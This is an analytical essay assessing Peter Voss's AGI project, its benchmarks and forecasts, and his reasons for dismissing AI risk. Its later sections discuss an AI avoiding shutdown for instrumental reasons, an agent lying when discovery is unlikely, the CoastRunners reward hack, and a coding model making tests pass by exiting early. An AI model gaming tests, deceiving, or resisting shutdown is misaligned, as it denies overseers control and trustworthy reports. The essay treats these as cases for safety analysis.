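Even if accurate, a score of 88.89% is low by Voss's own standard of reliability. He said on the podcast that an error rate of 3% or 5% makes LLMs unfit for a ten-step customer call. At 88.89% accuracy per step, a system has about a 31% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, compared with 60% at 95% accuracy. His commercial product presumably does better on its narrower work, since he reports that it handles just under 90% of contacts for the 1-800-Flowers group without a human agent.

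### How much of the design the test covered

The version of Aigo that was tested lacked much of the architecture that Voss and Jovanović describe. They acknowledge that it still relied on rule systems and hard-coded functions, no longer supported multimodal input or output, and lacked integrated support for low-level vectors. Their roadmap also lists concept formation as something to add, 21 years after Voss put it on his first list of future work. Because Aigo was not yet built around self-formed concepts, the test cannot show that such a system works.

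Voss writes in *The Secret is Out* that after some promising demonstrations around 2019, the company turned to call centres and added many hand-crafted rules for language, logic and business. He says it stepped into the Narrow AI trap "with eyes wide open". This may have been a sensible way to pay for research, and he puts the resulting revenue at more than $100 million. But if an engineer's rule told Aigo what "only" means, the engineer deserves credit for part of the 88.89% by Voss's own distinction between external and internal intelligence. Connecting the same rules to an ordinary database and asking it the same questions could show how much.

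Voss's grounding objection also applies to the 2023 version of Aigo. In 2002 he criticised Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand. He asked whether facts about cats and dogs could mean anything to a system that had never seen or interacted with an animal. Aigo had no senses either, but it could answer questions about Tina's cat. Either its concepts were as meaningless as he thought Cyc's were, or answering this kind of question does not require grounding.

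### INSA and the roadmap

Voss now calls his design INSA, for Integrated Neuro-Symbolic Architecture. It is supposed to handle both perceptual patterns and symbols, such as words and logical relations, in one shared store. In late 2024 the company resumed work on AGI. It removed all the hand-crafted rules and specialised code from its commercial engine and restored vision and other perceptual input. These changes address the most serious gaps in the 2023 system.

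Voss describes the learning mechanisms as relatively simple, including pattern matching, prediction, association, imitation and some reinforcement, with "no backprop". A critical blog post, *INSA versus English* (2025), quotes him as also drawing on "the powerful non-brittle pattern matching ability of neural networks", and questions how this fits with learning in real time. The two are compatible because a neural network can learn without backpropagation. Growing Neural Gas, for instance, adjusts itself after every example. It is less clear that such methods can match backpropagation at recognising complex images or understanding language, and Voss offers no comparison.

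About half of Voss's team of 12 are what he calls AI psychologists, who write lessons and tests that roughly follow a child's development from the age of three. In an account that seems to date from around the start of 2026, he says the system had reached the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old, after less than ten person-years of work and without spending money on cloud training. The team was then working towards the level of a five-year-old. In later stages, the system would learn to reason more abstractly, understand other people's minds, and teach itself science and engineering to graduate level.

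Voss estimates that about 50 more people could complete this in 18 to 24 months, and sees no fundamental problems left, only engineering. This is hard to accept without evidence that the system now forms abstract concepts by itself, since the later stages depend on that ability. Progress through lessons designed by specialists doesn't show that the system could learn without them. Voss could fairly answer that children have teachers too, and that he expects the system to need less help as it develops. He could support this by publishing how many hours of preparation each new skill takes. If the number falls steeply from one stage to the next, the system is increasingly teaching itself.

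Although Voss calls LLMs a dead end, he plans to use them to help teach INSA common sense. He told the podcast that he had long worried about how to do this, and that LLMs had made it much more feasible. INSA could put the same question to an LLM in several ways, check the answers against other sources, and store the answers that hold up.

### Do existing benchmarks treat early AGI unfairly?

Voss says the company checks each stage with its own benchmarks and with standard cognitive tests, but he gives no scores. No independent evaluation of Aigo or INSA appears to have been published, and the August 2023 test is still the latest with numerical results. He explains the lack of benchmark results by saying that existing benchmarks are "misaligned" with AGI because they measure how much a system knows, while an early AGI will know very little.

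This was a reasonable complaint about many benchmarks in 2023. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that François Chollet shares it, and ARC-AGI-3 was his response. The puzzles require no language and little knowledge of the world. Leading models scored so low at first that, as late as July 2026, a twelve-person company would have beaten every leading laboratory with a score of 8%.

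Voss could object that games calibrated against adults are unfair to INSA, which had only recently regained its vision and which he says has the mind of a four-year-old. Other tests suit such a system better, such as BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, which uses the stages of child development to grade vision, language, cognition, movement, learning and values. The movement tasks would be unfair to a machine without a body, but most of the others would directly test Voss's claim about his system's mental age.

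The closest match to Aigo's 2023 test is the LTM Benchmark from the AI company GoodAI, which tests whether conversational agents can learn and adapt over long interactions. GoodAI says some of the benchmark's later tasks require an agent to connect separate pieces of information with each other and with what it already knows. Aigo's graph should be good at this.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) is particularly hard to reconcile with the claim that benchmarks only reward knowledge. It adapts psychologists' test batteries for people, and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57% of a well-educated adult's score. It identifies storing new long-term memories as a major weakness of these models, which is very close to Voss's diagnosis. Aigo would presumably lose marks for general knowledge but could still show an advantage on memory.

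Voss and Jovanović recommend that an outside party develop the benchmarks, so that a company does not design tests around what its system can already do. They add that the outsider should thoroughly understand the system and the theory behind it. This would help the outsider choose suitable tasks, but it also gives a company an easy way to dismiss any test its system fails. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* proposes the simpler protection of keeping the test questions hidden and comparing each system with a representative sample of adults. An evaluator could also use hidden questions to test Voss's central claim. Over a few weeks, the evaluator would teach several hundred invented facts to both INSA and an LLM with a notes file, correcting some of the facts along the way, and then ask both systems questions they had never encountered.

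## His AGI forecasts and his reasons for dismissing AI risk

Voss has believed since at least 2005 that AGI is only a few years away. In a December 2005 lecture, published as Voss (2006), he said that "no fundamental technology still needs to be invented". He was convinced that AGI would arrive in less than ten years, and his company projected three to six years, or between 2008 and 2011. He attached no condition to either forecast.

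The company's dates had passed by April 2014, when Danaylov listed Voss's "[revised] optimism" among the topics of an interview but gave no new dates. In *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?*, Faggella reports that Voss mentioned 18 months and three years as possible times until near-human AGI could find a market, though Faggella thought the question was still open. Faggella's interview is undated but seems to fall between 2013 and 2017, when Voss was running AGI Innovations.

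Voss later began to tie his forecasts to funding. In *The Path to General Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast interview with Andrew Grill that probably dates from 2023, he said human-level AI was possible in less than ten years "if enough effort was put into it". In his two most recent forecasts, he gave much shorter timelines, also with conditions.

| When he said it | Forecast | Condition | Implied date |
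|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Under 10 years; company projection of 3 to 6 | None | 2015 at the latest; 2008 to 2011 |
| Between about 2013 and 2017 | 18 months or 3 years, for marketable near-human AGI | None reported | 2020 at the latest |
| Probably 2023 | Under 10 years | Enough effort | About 2033 at the latest |
| Around the start of 2026 | 18 to 24 months | About 50 more people | Mid-2027 to early 2028, if hired at once |
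| Spring 2026 | About 18 months | More funding | Late 2027, if funded at once |

The 2005 forecast, the only one in the table that is both clearly dated and unconditional, was wrong. Voss doesn't seem to regard it as a technical misjudgement, since he told Boom Room that AGI could have been built 20 years ago with a lot of money and effort. But in 2005 he knew how small his company was and still expected it to finish within six years, so he must have badly misjudged either the work or his chances of funding it. His current claim that only engineering remains is very close to what he said in 2005.

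Voss's latest forecast would be fairly cheap to test. With 50 people added to his team of 12, 18 to 24 months of work comes to 93 to 124 person-years. At $250,000 per person-year, that would cost roughly $23 million to $31 million. Voss calls AGI a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity, so an investor who gave him even a 1% chance of success should be interested. In spring 2026 he was still looking for a partner, which suggests that most investors who have considered the plan think its chances are very poor. Voss instead says investors are "sheep" who follow trends. That may be true of many of them, but for his explanation to hold, it must have been true of nearly all of them for a long time.

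### Why AGI is late, according to Voss

Voss and Jovanović suggest that AGI doesn't exist yet because no project has combined the right theory with enough money. They say that very few of the field's tens of thousands of researchers work directly on AGI. Academics are rewarded for publishing, and companies for impressive demonstrations that bring in the next round of funding. Most leading researchers also come from statistics, mathematics or formal logic, which Voss and Jovanović think makes it hard for them to see what cognition requires.

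This explanation is difficult to refute because Voss can attribute a well-funded project's failure to the wrong theory and the failure of a project that uses his theory to too little money. The claim that few people work on AGI has a similar problem. Voss and Jovanović count research as direct work on AGI only if it is an identified step in a detailed overall plan, and they say that research on generative AI doesn't meet this standard. A laboratory could therefore spend billions of dollars trying to build AGI and still not count as working on it.

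The explanation also conflicts with Voss's 2005 argument that nobody could prevent AGI, because too many people around the world had access to the essential information. If he is right that hardly any of them used it, access was not enough to make AGI inevitable.

Voss's account of the Narrow AI trap is more convincing, at least for his own company. He told Faggella that hard-coding human knowledge into a system always gets good results more quickly and cheaply. The 1-800-Flowers group, for example, used to hire 3,000 temporary staff for two weeks around Valentine's Day. Voss told Boom Room that setting up his system for a job like this cost several hundred thousand dollars, much of it for entering business rules and other knowledge by hand. A version that could read the manuals and learn the job would have been far more valuable, but the customer needed a working system by February.

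Voss tried to protect his research by using the call-centre business to fund AGI Innovations as a separate laboratory. According to Boom Room, investors in that venture also pushed him to commercialise sooner. But he told Grill that having a product gave the company a "fantastic reality check" on which problems it needed to solve.

The trap explains much less about the rest of the field. The companies under the most pressure for quick results produced language models, which Voss himself describes as much broader than earlier systems. If that pressure always made AI narrower, those companies should have produced the narrowest systems. Voss can reply that language models still can't learn as they go, but that objection isn't about narrowness.

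Voss could make his explanation testable by saying in advance how much money and time would be enough. His estimate of 50 people and two years comes close to doing this. If he got both and the system still could not teach itself at graduate level, lack of resources would no longer be a good explanation. He has been clearer about what would refute his view of LLMs. He told Intel that he would reconsider the path to AGI if someone found a way to train a model in bulk and then update it in real time.

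### How quickly AGI would improve itself

In the 2005 lecture, Voss expected a "firm take-off", in which a machine that was ready to learn by itself would far surpass people within months. He placed this between predictions of 24 hours and predictions of decades. In *Cognitive AI with Peter Voss*, a later IN CLEAR FOCUS interview, he repeats the underlying idea that a human-level AI can improve itself.

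Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2012 description of this feedback loop by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. When a machine improves its own intelligence, it also improves the intelligence that will make the next improvement. If the first redesign takes 30 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the twentieth takes about four days, and any number of redesigns would fit within 300 days.

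The result changes if part of the work cannot speed up. If building hardware and running tests takes 15 of the original 30 days, and only the other 15 shrink, the twentieth redesign still takes about 17 days, and the total time grows without limit as redesigns continue. Voss mentioned such limits, including how fast people can install new hardware, but he did not explain why they would still allow a takeoff within months. Vinding also cites the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argues that the loop is less of a break with the past than it seems, because people already use their latest technology to build the next generation.

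Voss thought AGI would advance faster than the legal system or society could adapt. Such a fast takeoff would make safety more urgent, because people would have little time to notice if the first AGI had the wrong goals. Much would therefore depend on whether Voss was right that it would not have them.

### Why Voss expects AGI to be benign

Voss's oldest reason for dismissing AI risk is that human ambitions come from evolution. He said in 2005 that an AGI would have a mind of its own "in some very important sense", but would have no agenda for its life unless someone designed one. He thought it very unlikely that AGIs would even desire life or liberty. Two decades later, he told Boom Room that an AI has no "selfish gene" and that the idea of AI killing everyone is "nonsense". He also said that a whole industry had attracted billions of dollars to spread this fear, but even if that is true,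 it doesn't show whether the fear is justified.

He also believes that rationality makes a mind more moral. Voss said in the lecture that honesty and integrity are "just a by-product of rationality". He expected AGI to help people behave better, for instance by asking someone about to lose their temper whether that is a good idea. He has since told the Data Engineering Podcast that an AGI would reason better than people because it has no ego to defend and no tribe to agree with, and that several AGIs could check one another's conclusions.

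In 2005 he was more worried about people misusing AGI than about AGI itself. He found a machine that is purely a tool much more frightening than one with a mind of its own, because a tool is only as moral as the person using it, while a machine with its own mind may turn out to be "benign, rational, and moral". He also conceded that it mattered who built the first AGI, since a machine the military designed to kill enemies would presumably differ from one his company designed to help people.

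In recent years, Voss has put more weight on intelligence itself as a safeguard. He told Intel that many problems with AI arise because it isn't intelligent enough, and that more intelligence will make it safer. On this view, an AI that killed people while trying to help them would lack intelligence, because it would have grossly misunderstood what they wanted. But he also told Boom Room that developers must train an AGI to promote human flourishing and to approach every conversation with that aim in mind.

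This last requirement is sensible, but it undermines his original argument. An AGI with no agenda would help a terrorist as readily as a doctor. To refuse the terrorist, it has to care about something besides what its user wants. Voss therefore needs AGI to have good values, not just to lack bad ones. The question becomes whether developers can reliably give it those values.

His plans for a personal assistant make the problem harder. In *A Look into the Future with Artificial General Intelligence* (Voss, 2024), he imagines everyone in the world having an assistant that "serves your agenda". He told Intel that it should be able to run on a device like a smartphone. In 2005, however, one of his main fears was that individuals and small groups could do more and more damage to society. If each assistant always does what its owner wants, he would be giving those people the kind of tool he feared.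 If it refuses dangerous requests, its owner doesn't fully control it. When Grill asked whether machines might overrule people, Voss said that their designers would decide who had the final say. That leaves open what the designers should decide, and how they would stop owners from changing a system that runs on their own devices.

Voss expected legal limits on AGI to be largely ineffective and relied on a group of advisers to guide his company. In 2024 he warned that large technology companies could shape the rules to protect themselves. Both concerns are reasonable, but without effective regulation, safety would depend heavily on the good intentions of whoever builds AGI first.

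### Does intelligence bring good values?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis directly challenges Voss's view. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any final goal. On this view, intelligence helps an agent work out how to achieve its goals but doesn't determine what they are. Myers and Everett conclude from this in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that greater intelligence alone cannot make AI less dangerous.

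Voss could answer that a rational agent will be honest because honesty serves its goals. This is often true, but it depends on the agent's situation. Suppose a lie gains an agent 10 units of whatever it values, and being discovered loses it 100. If the chance of discovery is 20%, lying loses it 10 units on average, so it has reason to tell the truth. If it becomes intelligent enough to cut that chance to 5%, lying gains it 5 units on average, so it has reason to lie. An agent that values honesty for its own sake would still tell the truth, but it did not get that value from calculation alone.

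Voss's own view of human drives makes this problem worse for him. The subtitle of his essay on ethics, "Rational Principles for Optimal Living", suggests that he thinks virtues are rational because they help people live well. An AGI that doesn't care whether it lives would not have that reason to be virtuous.

His complaint about current LLMs also supports Bostrom. Voss told Boom Room that chatbots have encouraged suicidal users partly because the chatbots don't understand what they are doing and partly because their developers optimised them for engagement and agreement. More intelligence would improve their understanding, but a more intelligent chatbot that still aimed to maximise engagement might be better at keeping people hooked.

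The orthogonality thesis shows only that a dangerous AGI is possible, so Voss can accept it and still argue that developers will choose good goals and succeed in teaching them. He has some evidence about his own system. He told Boom Room that his team can retrain it from scratch in minutes to an hour or two, and then runs more than 20,000 lines of tests to check that it still responds as they want. This is an advantage while the system is small and the team controls what it is taught. The advantage will be harder to keep once the system has spent months choosing its own reading, because retraining would mean repeating or discarding what it learned, and the tests would cover only a small part of what it could do.

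### Goals that nobody designed

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A machine with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of winning at chess would both have reason to keep running, acquire resources and prevent anyone from changing their goals, because each makes success more likely. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals.

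Instrumental goals, which an AI pursues because they help it achieve another goal, are a problem for Voss because they do not require a selfish gene. One of his favourite examples is an AGI that teaches itself to be a cancer researcher and is then copied a million times to work on the disease. Suppose it has a 60% chance of finding a treatment if it keeps running and no chance if someone switches it off. If it chooses actions only by how likely they are to produce a treatment, it has reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it a desire to live.

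The argument depends on how the machine makes decisions, because a machine that also gives enough weight to obeying an instruction to stop will stop. A system that answers one question and then waits for the next has little use for survival or resources, so Voss's claim that AGI would have no agenda is plausible for a simple assistant. It is much less plausible for the machine he wants to build. Voss and Jovanović write that intelligent entities must adapt to changing goals by themselves and "proactively initiate actions". That independence would make the cancer researcher useful, but it would also give it more opportunities to treat human control as an obstacle.

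Training can also give a system aims that its designers did not intend. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The developers wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for points, which the game gives for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

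Language models that write code have done something similar. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) reports that an OpenAI model in training sometimes passed the automatic tests of its code without solving the problem, for instance by making the program exit before all the tests had run. The model often stated this plan in its written reasoning.

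Both cases count against Voss's claim that an AI will have an agenda only if someone designs one, because the developers designed a reward and got an aim they did not want. The coding model also fits poorly with his view that misbehaviour comes from too little intelligence, since its reasoning shows it deliberately evaded the task. But neither case shows that AI wants to kill people or to survive for its own sake.

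Voss could also fairly object that both systems learned by backpropagation, which his system does not use. But he lists "some reinforcement learning" among its main mechanisms, and his staff constantly test the system and change its lessons based on the results. A system that learns from approval might learn to seek approval instead of learning what its teachers meant. It is an open question whether this happens in his system, and he could investigate it by giving the system tests that it could pass without doing what its teachers asked.

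### What his view of language models implies about risk

If Voss is right that LLMs cannot become AGI, there is good reason to worry less about the next few versions of ChatGPT taking over the world. A model that cannot keep what it learns is less likely to improve itself without help, or to pursue a plan of its own for years.

AI can do serious harm without meeting Voss's definition of AGI. A model capable enough to help a criminal write malicious software is dangerous even if it learns nothing permanently from the experience. Showing that LLMs fall short of AGI therefore doesn't show that they are safe, and Voss doesn't consistently treat them as safe either. He calls them "inscrutable, un-auditable, unexplainable, unsafe", and in 2024 he said that critical uses of generative AI required "enormous guardrails". He presents this mainly as a problem for companies' legal and marketing departments.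 Inscrutability is also a reason to worry about misalignment, because developers who cannot see why a model behaves well in tests have less reason to expect it to behave well elsewhere.

Voss's technical case against LLMs supports his optimism about AGI even less. In 2005, long before ChatGPT, he held that AGI would be benign, and he applies this view to the machine he hopes to build. If his criticism of LLMs is correct and his system succeeds, the world will have an AI that learns continuously, acts on its own initiative and can improve itself, which are the abilities that make Omohundro's argument most worrying.

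Voss's best argument for the safety of his design is that people may be able to inspect it. Its developers could find a harmful belief in the knowledge graph and correct it more easily than in an LLM. He also says the company will release its technology only after fully validating that its learning and reasoning are transparent, safe and reliable. But a goal could arise from how the system combines thousands of harmless entries when it makes a plan, rather than appear in the graph as one readable entry. To show that transparency makes the system safe, Voss would need to let outsiders examine the graph and see whether they can predict what the system will do in situations it has never encountered.
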